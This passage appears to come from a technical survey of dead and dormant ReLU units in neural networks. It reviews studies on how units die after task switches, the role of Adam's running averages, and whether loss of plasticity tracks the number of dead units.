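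These losses of 3.5 and 8.6 points with Adam show that losing too many units harms a network, even on a single task. But the harm comes from making extra units die, and deleting them afterwards adds almost nothing to it. In an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, final accuracy was about the same whether the dead units were kept or deleted during training. Deleted units can't revive, so the few that would have revived can't have contributed much on this task.

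### Silent on most inputs or on all of them

Language models that use ReLUs have very few active units at any moment. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each layer contains a small network with one hidden layer that processes each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) found that about half of the hidden outputs in the language model T5-Base were nonzero before training, but only about 3% were afterwards.

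A figure like that doesn't show how many units are dead. Suppose two layers of four units each receive the same four inputs. The table shows which unit is active on each input.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer A | unit 1 | unit 2 | unit 3 | unit 4 |
| Layer B | unit 1 | unit 1 | unit 1 | unit 1 |

In both layers, 75% of the outputs are zero. But layer A has no dead units, and each of its units can learn from one of the inputs. Layer B has three dead units and a fourth that is active on every input.

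T5 resembles layer A. Li and colleagues ran 409,600 tokens through a trained T5 model and found no dead units in its first layer. The other layers were similar. About 93.5% of the units were active on less than 10% of the tokens, and the least active unit responded to roughly four tokens, or about 0.001%. Sparse activity may even help. When the researchers kept only the largest outputs in each layer and set the rest to zero, the models performed about as well as before and were more robust to wrong labels and corrupted images.

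Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, trace this sparsity to the first steps of training. In a new network with a squared-error loss, raising the preactivation of an active unit i changes the network's output in some random direction vᵢ. This direction is as likely to point away from the correct answer as towards it, so on average the answer drops out of the gradient, which leaves

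average of ∂L/∂zᵢ = Σⱼ (average of vᵢ · vⱼ) × hⱼ

where hⱼ is the output of unit j. ReLU outputs are never negative, and the paper proves that the averages of vᵢ · vⱼ aren't either, so the gradient is positive and training lowers the preactivation. Put simply, a new network's outputs are mostly noise, and shrinking them reduces the error. The drift occurs even when the data are random numbers. In a small language model, GPT-nano, 89% of preactivations were negative after training.

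Shvetsov and colleagues then varied the share of zero outputs in four kinds of network. On a curve fitted to all the results, performance was about 98% of the best level at 70% zeros, 87% at 90% zeros and 71% at 95% zeros, though the curve accounts for only 57% of the variation. GPT-nano's performance barely fell until 91% of its outputs were zero, while a plain fully connected network did no better than guessing when 95% were zero. These percentages can't be taken as safe levels of dead units, because the networks could still use different units for different inputs.

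### Dead units in language models

Some language models have many dead units. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained a six-layer model with 32,768 hidden units per layer and measured both kinds of inactivity.

| Layer | Units active on an average token | Units active on at least one of 8,192 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
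| First | 4.1% | 13.3% |
| Third | 7.1% | 71.0% |
| Last | 3.0% | 95.6% |

The last layer has fewer active units per token than the first, but nearly all of its units respond to some input. In the first layer, 87% of the units were inactive across the whole sample.

The same pattern appears in much larger models. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, examined the OPT family, which ranges from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the units never activated on over 20 million tokens of varied text and code. All the layers with many dead units were in the first half of the network, and larger models generally had more. The 350-million-parameter model, which places its normalization layers differently from the others, had none, so size alone doesn't determine how many units die.

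Voita and colleagues suggest that the early layers detect simple patterns, of which there are relatively few. Many live units in these layers respond only to a particular word and its variants, such as "school", "schools" and "schooling". A very wide layer may have more units than there are patterns worth detecting. They also note that the silent units might respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. A unit that fires on one token in 20 million could go unnoticed, yet it would have fired about 9,000 times over the 180 billion tokens used to train the OPT models.

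Neither explanation implies that the dead units hurt these models. But the models' good performance doesn't show that the units are harmless without a comparison to similar models in which fewer units died.

### Removing weights instead of silencing units

Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made networks sparse differently, by permanently setting randomly chosen individual weights to zero before training. Each layer uses M ⊙ W, where W contains the weights, M contains ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries.

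A unit that loses 800 of its 1,000 incoming weights can still be active and train the other 200, whereas a dead unit keeps all 1,000 but can't train any of them. Removing 80% of the weights between two wide layers leaves 20% of the connections, and nearly every unit still works. If 80% of the units in each layer die instead, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the weights still connect live units.

The agents in this study learned to control simulated humanoids and dogs, using an architecture with residual connections and layer normalization. Ordinary networks did worse once they grew beyond about 17 million parameters, while sparse ones continued to improve. In networks with 109 million parameters, scores rose as the share of removed weights increased towards 90%, and on some tasks they were up to 40% higher than with all weights kept. In networks with 4.5 million parameters, removing a few weights helped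 slightly, but removing many lowered scores.

The value networks of the large ordinary agents also accumulated dormant units, and their gradients collapsed late in training. The large sparse agents avoided both problems. Periodic resets greatly improved the ordinary agents but not the sparse ones, which suggests that the sparse agents had lost little plasticity.

This is good evidence that a large network can do without most of its connections, even when its targets keep changing. It doesn't show that dormant units are harmless, because the better agents had fewer of them. Nor does it show that dormancy made the ordinary agents perform worse, because the sparse networks also had smaller weights, more varied features and less interference between the gradients of different examples. In a separate test, agents that use each experience once and then discard it also scored higher when most of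 their weights started at zero but could change during training, so the connections don't have to be removed permanently.

### The next task

The decisive objection is that a unit with no use on the present task might be useful on a later one, but the network can't train it if it stays dead. Experiments that delete dead units and find the same accuracy don't resolve this objection, because deleting a dead unit doesn't change the network's predictions.

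None of these seven studies trained a network on one task and then measured how well it learned another. Li et al. and Voita et al. mainly examined trained models, and most of the other experiments used a fixed dataset. Ma et al. came closest because their agents' targets and experience changed during training, but each agent learned only one task, and the resets tested its plasticity indirectly.

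The best evidence for this view comes from Wild and Anderson's experiment on continued learning. They paused training at step 50,000 of a million and identified the units that were inactive throughout a batch of 8,192 tokens, about 30% of the total. They then forced these units to output zero for the rest of training. The model's accuracy over that period was statistically indistinguishable from that of an unrestricted model, but performance collapsed when they disabled the same share of units at random. The inactive units were therefore unnecessary both for what the model had already learned and for what it learned later. This supports the more general argument that dead units hamper later learning only if too few live ones remain.

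However, the model kept learning from the same collection of text, and another of Wild and Anderson's experiments suggests that training a new model is different. They trained one in which each layer was only as wide as the number of units an earlier model had ended up using. It did substantially worse than the earlier model, so the other units were probably not superfluous from the beginning. It also left a similar share of its own units unused, with only 1,364 of the 7,455 units in its first layer active by the end. A large stock of random units seems to help early in training, even though many of them later become inactive. A very different task may also require such a stock, and a network with many dead units would have fewer to draw on.

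Spare units that suffice for one task could also run out over hundreds of tasks. In the MNIST experiments of Dufort-Labbé and colleagues, units stopped dying once the network fitted its training data, because the gradients and their noise vanished. Switching tasks brings both back, so more units could die. However, Nakatsuka and Kubo's network lost no plasticity with nearly half of its last hidden layer dead.

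## Why units die when the task changes, and whether they recover

A network can run out of live units over a long sequence of tasks only if units die faster than they recover. Both rates depend on how training changes the units' preactivations, especially just after a task switch.

### Death on an unchanging task

Some networks lose their signal before training starts. Take a new network with L layers of n units each, where each unit is silent on a given input with probability one half. A whole layer is silent with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and in that case no information about the input gets past it. The probability that every layer has at least one active unit is therefore

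(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^L

Rister and Rubin prove that this is a lower bound on the probability that a new network can be trained at all. The true probability can be higher because a network blocked on one input may still work on another. For a network with 20 layers, the bound is 28% with 4 units per layer and 98% with 10. Most networks in plasticity research are much wider than that.

In those networks, units die mainly during training. When Dufort-Labbé and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the number of dead units rose sharply early in training and then levelled off. Higher learning rates and smaller batches killed more units, since both make the weights move more erratically. Errors and gradients are also large early in training, and they become large again when the task changes.

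### The first steps after a switch

Suppose a network has memorized its labels and gives the right one a probability of 99.9% on every image, with the rest spread evenly over the other nine classes. Then the labels change at random. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, and it jumps from almost zero to an average of about 8.2. Giving every class a probability of 10% would lower the loss to 2.3, so the network can remove more than 70% of its loss before it learns any of the new labels.

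In 2024, Lyle and colleagues observed this sequence in a small fully connected network. They trained it on MNIST images with random labels, then reshuffled the labels and continued training with the same weights and optimizer state. In the first phase after the reshuffle, which they call erasing, the network quickly lost confidence in its wrong predictions, and the number of dead units jumped at the same time.

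The updates to the first layer explain the jump, because they tended to raise a unit's preactivation on all training images or lower it on all of them. Shrinking the large wrong outputs reduces the loss on almost every image, so the gradients from different images point in largely the same direction. These gradients are also large because the errors are large. A unit dies if the updates lower its preactivations far enough, and becomes linearized if they raise them far enough.

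Once the network lost confidence in its old predictions, it began to learn the new labels. Learning them requires different changes for different images, so the gradients became more varied and some of the dead units became active again. Lyle and colleagues add that the network recovers only if enough of its units are still unsaturated. In convolutional networks with other activation functions, they found similar jumps in the number of linearized units right after a task switch.

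### Adam's oversized steps

The optimizer can make the first phase much more violent. Lyle and colleagues described the problem in 2023, using a version of Adam's step with two small constants:

step = learning rate × m / (√(v + ε̄) + ε)

Here m and v are again the running averages of the gradient and its square. By default, ε̄ is zero and ε is tiny. By the end of a memorized task, the gradients have almost vanished, so m and v are both close to zero. After the switch, the gradient for some weight jumps to a new value G. If it stays there for k steps, then

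m = (1 − 0.9ᵏ) × G

v = (1 − 0.999ᵏ) × G²

Adam divides m by the square root of v, so G cancels out once both have caught up with the new gradient. This takes m a few dozen steps but v thousands, and until v catches up, the denominator is too small. The table shows the resulting step size in multiples of the learning rate, ignoring ε and ε̄. In the last column, v also keeps only 0.9 of its value from one step to the next.

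| Steps after the switch | v keeps 0.999 | v keeps 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

With the default settings, the first ten steps after a switch add up to about 55 times the learning rate, compared with about 10 times for ten ordinary steps and about 6 times in the last column. In the earlier example, the unit that went silent after 334 ordinary Adam steps would need only about 60.

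Lyle and colleagues tested this on a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained to memorize random labels for 5,000 MNIST images. With the default settings, training soon diverged. Most of the ReLUs died, and the network failed on tasks that a newly initialized one could learn perfectly. Lowering the retention of v from 0.999 to 0.9 and raising ε̄ from 0 to 0.001 prevented the collapse. An ε̄ of 0.001 keeps the denominator above about 0.03, so very small gradients no longer produce full-sized steps. They changed both settings together, so it isn't clear how much each one helped.

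The same jump can happen in a DQN agent when it updates the older copy of its network, which changes the targets. DQN agents commonly use a much larger ε than the default in optimization software, which may help keep them stable. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues suspect that the mismatch between the two averages also kills units on fixed tasks. A unit with tiny gradients has a tiny v, so a few noisy batches can move its weights far. But Adam can't be the only cause, because up to a quarter of the units died in the networks that Dohare and colleagues trained with plain SGD.

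### Why the push is usually downward

Even if updates after a task switch can move a unit either way, many units end up on the negative side of the ReLU. Nakatsuka and Kubo attribute this to what the network learned from the old labels.

Their argument concerns a unit in the last hidden layer, whose outgoing weights lead directly to the class scores. These weights are known as the readout. While the network learns the old task, the weight from the unit to a class tends to grow if the unit is active on images of that class. In the model, the weight to class c is

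v_c = v⁰_c + κ × Σₙ (yₙc − 1/C) × φ(zₙ)

where yₙc is 1 if image n had the old label c and 0 otherwise, C is the number of classes, and φ(zₙ) is the unit's output on image n. The term v⁰_c is unrelated to the old labels. The number κ measures how closely the readout is aligned with them. Nakatsuka and Kubo prove that, with equally common classes, κ is positive whenever the training loss is below log C, which is the loss from giving every class the same probability. Any network that has learned to do better than that has an aligned readout.

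Now the labels change at random. The network still confidently predicts the old ones, but each class is now correct with probability 1/C. For cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to a class score is the predicted probability minus the target. Averaged over the possible new labels, this is yₙc − 1/C, the same expression that appears in the readout. Multiplying it by the readout weights and summing over classes gives the derivative with respect to the unit's output. The contributions of other images average to zero, leaving κ(1 − 1/C)φ(zₙ). A unit that responded strongly to an image helped produce a prediction that is now wrong, so gradient descent lowers its output in proportion to that response.

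Going back through the unit multiplies this by the activation derivative. Summing over the images gives the push on the unit's mean preactivation:

S = κ(1 − 1/C) × Σₙ Kₙ φ′(zₙ) φ(zₙ)

One SGD step changes the mean preactivation by −ηS/N, where η is the learning rate and N is the number of images. The path factor Kₙ = μ·xₙ + 1 converts a push on image n into a change in the mean, where xₙ is the layer's input for image n and μ is the average input over all images.

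Suppose κ is 0.1, there are ten classes, every path factor is 1, and a ReLU has preactivations of 2, 1 and −1 on three images. The constant in front of the sum is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

| Preactivation | Output | Activation derivative | Contribution to S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

S is 0.27. A positive S lowers the mean, so one step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers it by 0.1 × 0.27 / 3 = 0.009. The third image contributes nothing. For a ReLU, output times derivative is never negative, so S can't be negative if the path factors are positive. With a leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.1, the third image would contribute −0.0009, which would raise the mean slightly. If the leaky ReLU's preactivations follow a bell curve and the path factors are equal, the upward and downward effects balance when only about 4% of inputs are on the positive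 side, whereas a ReLU has no such balance point.

The derivation assumes random old and new labels, confident predictions, and hidden outputs that don't depend on the old labels. The last assumption is far from true. In networks with one hidden layer, changes in the hidden units' outputs produced 74–95% of the renewed alignment after each task. Even so, except with leaky ReLU, the formula matched the direction of the average gradient over possible new labels for 90–100% of the units, though it accounted for only 13–60% of the gradient's size. Within 200 Adam updates of a switch, 82–100% of the live units had moved in the negative direction.

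Real labels can weaken the push toward inactivity. If a unit responds to images of a new class and its readout weight already favours that class, training on the new labels helps keep it active. Nakatsuka and Kubo separate this effect from the push that random labels would produce. In a convolutional network that kept receiving new CIFAR-100 classes, the effect was only 7–12% as large as the random-label push. In early tasks on Continual ImageNet, where all tasks share the same two outputs, it was about half as large.

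### Blocking the push

For a unit with weights w, bias b, and average input μ, the mean preactivation is w·μ + b. It can fall because the weights change, because the bias changes, or because earlier layers change μ. With raw pixels, the weights matter most. If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image and all entries of μ were 0.5, a gradient step on that image would change the mean preactivation in proportion to 3,072 × 0.25 + 1 = 769, with the bias contributing only the 1. Subtracting the average input makes μ zero, so changes to the weights no longer affect the mean preactivation, but the bias can still lower it.

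Nakatsuka and Kubo tested this on random-label CIFAR-10 with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, trained with Adam. They subtracted the average from the input images, the hidden layers' outputs, or both. In a fourth version, they also suppressed the biases by resetting the first layer's to zero after every update and steadily shrinking the second layer's. The table gives the median online accuracy of ten runs over tasks 31 to 50.

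| Averages subtracted from | Biases suppressed | Online accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | no | 11.3% |
| Hidden outputs | no | 11.3% |
| Input images | no | 11.3% |
| Both | no | 98.7% |
| Both | yes | 98.5% |

Subtracting only one of the averages shifted the unit deaths to the layer whose inputs were still uncentred. With centred images but uncentred hidden outputs, the first layer had no dead units after the first task, but every unit in the second layer was dead by task 50.

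The two successful versions differed in accuracy only in longer runs. Over tasks 181 to 200, all ten networks with free biases had declined, averaging 62.98% accuracy, while networks with suppressed biases averaged 99.03%. This is good evidence that sinking biases can eventually ruin a network even when its inputs are centred. A convolutional network gave a similar result over tasks 21 to 30, with 49.5% accuracy for free biases and 94.2% for suppressed biases, although the accuracy of the version with free biases also changed a lot with numerical precision.

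The unmodified network is a less useful comparison because raw pixel inputs had already killed most of its first layer before any labels changed. By the end of the first task, 98.5% of that layer was dead, and the network's online accuracy on the task was 13.3%. Under Adam, a step that moves every weight by 0.001 in the same direction changes the preactivation on the grey image above by about 1.5, which could make a new unit inactive in a single step.

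Nakatsuka and Kubo note several limits to their explanation. They found that suppressing the biases was necessary only with random labels, since centring alone was enough on Continual ImageNet. In a network that alternated between hard and easy sets of real CIFAR-100 classes, blocking both paths lowered accuracy by 6 to 12 points on every hard task from the third onwards. On Permuted MNIST, blocking both paths removed only about 80% of the loss of plasticity. These paths also don't explain the losses they saw in networks with batch normalization. All the comparisons used Adam.

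The link from the old labels to the downward push also has less experimental support than the later steps. It was tested by removing the part of the output error common to all images in a batch before it reached the hidden layers. This prevented a temporary slowdown in one centred network but lowered accuracy by 20.9 points on Continual ImageNet. The claim that the readout starts the decline therefore rests on the derivation and on gradient measurements.

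### Sudden and gradual change

If confident errors cause much of the damage, changing the task gradually should help. Lyle and colleagues tested this in 2024 with convolutional networks that memorized random CIFAR-10 labels. At each change they replaced between 1% and 100% of the labels, making smaller changes more often so that all the networks had to learn the same total number of new labels. Replacing 1% at a time hardly interfered with learning, but replacing 10% led to a rapid decline, and larger fractions led to even steeper ones. This held for ReLU and for two activation functions that don't go completely flat, so unit death can't explain the whole effect.

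*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* reports the same pattern on four sequences of tasks, two with images and two with text. One method blends the pixels of the old and new images, and another mixes examples from the old task with a growing share from the new one. Random labels are changed in two steps. Each old label is blended into a uniform target, which gives every class the same probability, and that target is then blended into the new label.

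At the halfway point, a network that fits its targets gives every class a probability of 1/C. In Nakatsuka and Kubo's formula, the push at a switch depends on the difference between the predictions and 1/C, so it is zero at that point. The network still has to lose its old confidence, but it does so in small steps, which gives Adam's averages time to adjust.

The paper has a different explanation, based on the shape of the loss. A small change of task shifts a minimum only slightly, so gradient descent can follow it, but a sudden change can leave the weights in a poor local minimum. The proof assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction around the minimum. The loss is flat along the weights of a dead unit, so the proof doesn't cover a network that already has dead units.

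Making abrupt changes rare is not enough, since the networks of Dohare and colleagues lost accuracy even with a million examples between permutations.

### How a dead unit can come back

A dead unit gets no gradient from the task, so something other than its own learning has to raise its preactivation. In the middle of a network, this is usually a change in earlier layers. Suppose a dead unit has weights (1, −1) and a bias of −0.5. If the layer below outputs (1, 2) for some image, the unit's preactivation is −1.5. If that layer later changes and outputs (2, 1) for the same image, the preactivation rises to 0.5 and the unit becomes active again, even though its own weights haven't changed.

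First-layer units have no layer below them, so only new data can revive them in this way. Random-label tasks keep the same images, so a first-layer unit that is dead on all of them has almost no way to recover. The units that became active again in Lyle and colleagues' experiment were therefore probably in deeper layers. If a whole layer dies, the layers below it also stop learning, unless skip connections carry gradient around it. Only a change in the data can then alter the dead layer's inputs.

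Changes in earlier layers can also shift units downwards. Nakatsuka and Kubo measured this in a convolutional network with leaky ReLUs. During the 200 updates after a task switch, 84–100% of the units in the last hidden layer shifted downwards, and changes in earlier layers accounted for at least 97% of the shift. The last hidden layer recovered before the task ended, but the earlier layers shifted further down from task to task. Leaky ReLUs always pass some gradient, so dead ReLUs, which pass none, might not have recovered as well.

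Weight decay shrinks weights by a small percentage at every step, including those of dead units. But if it shrinks a unit's weights and bias by the same percentage, the preactivation shrinks by that percentage too, so a negative preactivation stays negative. Random noise is more effective, as Dufort-Labbé and colleagues showed in experiments on MNIST.

Even when units become active again, the network may not recover. Nakatsuka and Kubo began suppressing the biases of a centred convolutional network after it had deteriorated. Suppressing biases had prevented this damage in other runs. Here, activation derivatives rose again, but accuracy improved by only 2.9 points on average, and only in seven of ten runs.

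### How many units revive

Sokar and colleagues concluded that dormant units in Atari agents usually stay dormant. At each point in training, they compared the set X of units that were dormant in the last hidden layer with the set Y of units that had been dormant before. They used the overlap coefficient:

overlap = (number of units in both sets) / (size of the smaller set)

The overlap rose during training, but a high value doesn't rule out recovery. Suppose 100 units have been dormant at some time and 20 are dormant now, all of them among the 100. The coefficient divides the number of shared units by the size of the smaller set, so it is 20/20 = 1, although 80 units have recovered. It shows that the units now dormant have been dormant before, but measuring permanence would require dividing by the number of units that were ever dormant. In these agents the total number of dormant units kept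 rising, which makes recovery on that scale unlikely, but the coefficient can't rule out a small, steady rate of recovery.

Sokar and colleagues also deleted every unit they found dormant during training, and the agents played as well as before. If many of those units had been about to revive and become useful, performance should have dropped. The result doesn't distinguish between units that never revive and units that revive without contributing anything. Each agent learned only one game, so there was no later task that might have required the deleted units.

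Dufort-Labbé and colleagues applied the same coefficient to an 18-layer network learning CIFAR-10. With Adam, over 99% of the units that died stayed dead. With SGD and momentum, about 75% were still dead at the end of training. Most revivals happened when the experimenters lowered the learning rate, and most revived units soon died again. The optimizer seems to affect how long units stay dead as well as how many die. But the images and labels never changed, so these rates may not apply after a task switch, when gradients are large again and new inputs may activate the dead units.

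Nakatsuka and Kubo followed units across task switches, using a looser criterion than death: whether a unit was active on less than half of the images. Their networks had one hidden layer, and by the end of the second task all 1,000 units, 200 for each of five activation functions, met this criterion. At the end of later tasks, only four units were ever active on at least half of the images again, and all four had dropped back by the end of the next task. None of them was a ReLU. ReLUs had little chance to recover in these networks, because the only hidden layer received the same images throughout.

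### Frozen and duplicate units as traps

Joudaki and colleagues' theorem about frozen units assumes that the units stay inactive on all later inputs, so it can't show whether death is permanent. If earlier layers or the data change enough to activate a unit, that assumption no longer holds and the unit can learn again.

The part of the theorem about duplicate units needs no such assumption about future inputs. Units can be trapped as duplicates even if their individual weights differ. Suppose units P and Q always have the same output h, and both feed units A and B in the next layer:

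| | To A | To B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From P | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| From Q | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A and B each receive 0.3h + 0.7h = h, so they too have equal outputs. If the outgoing weights of A and B are balanced in the same way, both also receive the same error signal δ. The gradient of each weight in the table is then h × δ. All four weights change by the same amount, so the sums stay equal and the duplicates remain duplicates on any data. Adam preserves this pattern if its running averages also start equal.

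To test this, Joudaki and colleagues enlarged trained networks by copying their units, then continued training. Under ordinary SGD, the copies in a fully connected network stayed identical. Dropout separated them, and so did adding noise 1% as large as the gradient for a single step. A small disturbance also separated the copies in a vision transformer, but the network stayed close to the duplicated state. A tiny disturbance can thus be enough to separate exact duplicates, but it may not be enough to revive a dead unit, since that requires the unit's preactivation to be already close to zero on some input.

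They also suggest why training leads networks towards these traps. A ReLU with a more negative bias reduces correlations between its inputs more strongly, so training that favours more varied features may also make units less active. This could explain units that fire on very few inputs, but it is a less convincing explanation for complete death, because a unit that always outputs zero adds no variety. In their experiments with 40 tasks built from small photographs, the share of dead or duplicate units rose as training accuracy fell, but this correlation doesn't show what caused units to die or become duplicates.

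### Revival through an orthogonality penalty

*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (Rosseau, Müller and Nowé, 2026) proposes a penalty that can reactivate dead ReLUs during ordinary training. The penalty is meant to keep each layer close to an isometry, a map that neither stretches nor shrinks signals. For this, the units' weight vectors should have length 1 and be orthogonal to each other, meaning their dot products are zero.

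A standard penalty for orthogonality is ‖WWᵀ − I‖², where the rows of W are the units' weight vectors and I is the identity matrix. Its gradient for unit i is proportional to

(|wᵢ|² − 1) wᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ) wⱼ

where the sum runs over the other units in the layer. The activation derivative doesn't appear in this formula, so the penalty moves the weights of dead units too. Weight decay only shortens a weight vector, but the sum over other units can also turn it.

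For example, a dead unit might have weights (−0.8, −0.6), no bias and non-negative inputs. Another unit in its layer has weights (0.6, 0.8), which we hold fixed for simplicity. The dot product of the two weight vectors is −0.96. The penalty turns the dead unit's weights until the dot product is zero, at (−0.8, 0.6). The dead unit's preactivation on the input (0, 1) rises from −0.6 to 0.6, so the unit can learn from the task again.

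If the other unit's weights were (0.6, −0.8), the two vectors would already be orthogonal, so the penalty would have no effect and the dead unit would stay dead. A weight matrix can be orthogonal even when some of its units output zero for all the data, so the penalty can revive a dead unit but isn't guaranteed to.

Rosseau and colleagues also built the penalty into AdamO, a version of Adam that applies it separately from the task gradient. Their methods matched or beat existing ones on supervised and reinforcement learning tasks designed to cause loss of plasticity. But the penalty also changes the weights of every live unit, so better scores alone can't show how much the revived units contributed.

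### Testing whether death is permanent

To settle how permanent death is, experimenters would have to follow individual units through many task switches. At the end of each task, they could check every unit on the whole training set, record which ones are dead, and then check whether those units are alive 1, 10 and 100 switches later. This would give the share of dead units that recover, by layer and optimizer, which the overlap coefficient doesn't show.

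Two further tests would help explain the recoveries. Freezing the earlier layers in a copy of the network would show how many recoveries depend on changes in those layers' weights. Silencing the revived units again while the network learns its next task would show whether they had become useful or were merely active.

In the first layer, the weights alone are sometimes enough to tell whether new images could activate a dead unit. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, no image can activate a unit whose bias and positive weights add up to zero or less. Counting these units after every task would give a minimum for the number that only noise, a penalty or a reset could bring back.

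## Whether learning ability follows the number of dead units

Nakatsuka and Kubo trained small networks on 500 tasks of Continual ImageNet and 500 of Permuted MNIST, with ten random seeds for each. Some networks with many dead units learned new tasks well, and some with few learned badly. The opposite should happen if dead units are the main reason networks lose plasticity. The researchers averaged the gap to networks trained from scratch over tasks 400 and 500. They decided in advance to count it as a loss of plasticity only if it averaged at least half a point and was positive for at least nine seeds. The table gives an example of each combination of many or few dead units with good or bad learning, all with a learning rate of 0.001.

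| | Plasticity lost | Plasticity kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many dead units | Unmodified network on Continual ImageNet: 90.0% of the last hidden layer dead, gap +28.2 points | Network with capped weights on Permuted MNIST: 91.3% of the first hidden layer dead, gap −3.4 points |
| Few or none | Network with batch normalization on Continual ImageNet: 0% of the last hidden layer dead, gap +11.0 points | Centred network with suppressed biases on Continual ImageNet: 0% of every hidden layer dead, gap −7.8 points |

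(The paper's main text has the dead fraction of the centred network falling "from 90.0% to 90.0%". This must be a slip, because the appendix gives 0.0% for all four hidden layers.)

### Half a layer dead without a loss

With a learning rate of 0.0001, the unmodified network on Continual ImageNet finished with 48.6% of the units in its last hidden layer dead, yet it was 4.1 points ahead of a fresh network. However, both networks learned slowly at this rate, and earlier tasks may have left the unmodified network with useful features. Its lead could combine a loss of about 5 points from dead units with a gain of about 9 from those features.

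A network with layer normalization, trained at the same low rate, had a similar share of dead units in its last hidden layer (40.0%) but was 17.1 points behind a fresh network. So the share of dead units alone doesn't predict the gap.

On Continual ImageNet, the pattern among networks without normalization layers looks more like a threshold. All eight networks with less than half of the units in their last hidden layer dead kept their plasticity, and the two with more than 70% dead lost it. The networks received different treatments, so they also differed in other ways, such as the size of their weights.

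### Completely dead layers

Runs varied widely around the average of 90.0%. At the end of task 490, the last hidden layer was completely dead in seven of the ten unmodified networks and 91% dead in an eighth. When that layer is completely dead, the network gives every image the same class scores, and no gradient reaches the earlier layers. Online accuracy over the last 50 tasks averaged 54.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In most of these networks, dead units are enough to explain why learning had stopped by then.

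The dead fraction and the gap also grew together over time. The share of dead units in the last hidden layer was 24.2% after the first task, 35.4% after the 50th and 90.0% after the 500th. The gap was 1.2 points at task 100, 27.3 at task 300 and 30.7 at task 500. But this doesn't show whether the dead units started the decline or something else both slowed learning and killed units.

An experiment on real CIFAR-100 classes provides some evidence that learning ability and the number of dead units are linked. Nakatsuka and Kubo adjusted the output biases at each task switch and froze the hidden layers for the next 200 updates. This reduced the gap by 7.9 points and the fraction of dead units in the second hidden layer by about 15 points. Adjusting the biases without the freeze had no clear effect on either. The freeze may also have prevented other kinds of damage, since it stopped all changes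 to the hidden layers during the most unstable part of training.

### The weight cap and the choice of layer

To cap the weights, Nakatsuka and Kubo recorded the length of each unit's incoming weight vector at the end of the first task. After every later update, they shortened any vector that had grown beyond its recorded length, without changing its direction. On Permuted MNIST, this removed the loss of plasticity, although nearly all of the first hidden layer was dead. The second hidden layer changed in the opposite direction:

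| Network | First layer dead | Second layer dead | Both layers | Gap to scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 15.7% | 80.0% | 48% | +8.1 |
| Capped weights | 91.3% | 18.8% | 55% | −3.4 |

The network that learned better had fewer dead units in its second layer, but more in its first layer and more in total. The capped network is therefore a counterexample to the rule that a network with fewer dead units in total learns better, but not to the same rule applied only to the last hidden layer.

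On Continual ImageNet, they capped the spread of each unit's preactivations instead. The gap shrank from 28.2 to 6.8 points, and the dead fraction of the last hidden layer fell from 90.0% to 71.3%. But the dead fraction rose from 0% to 85.6% in the second convolutional layer and from 35.0% to 66.9% in the first fully connected layer. If each convolutional channel counts as one unit, the share of dead units in the whole network rose from 54% to 65% while the loss of plasticity shrank.

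Capping the weights didn't always help, and its effect isn't simply to prevent units from dying. On random-label CIFAR-10, the cap raised late accuracy from 10.1% to 86.0% in a network with ELUs, whose slope fades gradually as the preactivation becomes more negative. A ReLU network on the same tasks stayed at 11.3%. In a ReLU network learning real CIFAR-100 classes, the cap lowered accuracy by 3.6 points and raised the share of dead units in the second layer from 34.2% to 39.9%.

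### Which inputs and when

These counts come from images of the task the network has just learned. On Permuted MNIST, the next task rearranges the pixels, which can reactivate units in the first layer. In the unmodified network, 35.9% of that layer was dead after task 50 but only 15.7% after task 500, so on average at least 20 of its 100 units must have become active again. Many of the capped network's dead units may likewise have become active as soon as the next task began. Counting dead units on the new images before training starts, as Dohare and colleagues did, makes more sense for predicting how well a network will learn a task.

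Whether a unit counts as dead also depends on which images are used to check it. For the real CIFAR-100 tasks, Nakatsuka and Kubo checked their fully connected network on the 2,500 images of the current five classes, but their convolutional network on 20 images from each of the 100 classes. If the current task had no bicycles, a unit that responds only to bicycles would count as dead in the first test but alive in the second. The first test shows whether a unit can learn from the current task, while the second gives a better idea of whether it might be useful later.

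Convolutional channels are also less likely than fully connected units to count as dead. Each channel applies the same weights at every position in an image, and it counts as alive if it is active at any of them. In the first layer of the Continual ImageNet network, a channel has 1,024 chances per image to be active, whereas a fully connected unit has one. No network in the appendix's table of dead fractions had a dead channel in that layer.

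In reinforcement learning, the inputs depend on the agent's earlier actions. *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates the dormant fraction from a buffer of training observations, scoring each unit relative only to the units that remain after pruning. It treats this fraction as a "correlative" indicator of the ability to learn. He and Liu warn that a different input distribution can change which units are judged dormant.

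### Losses with few dead units

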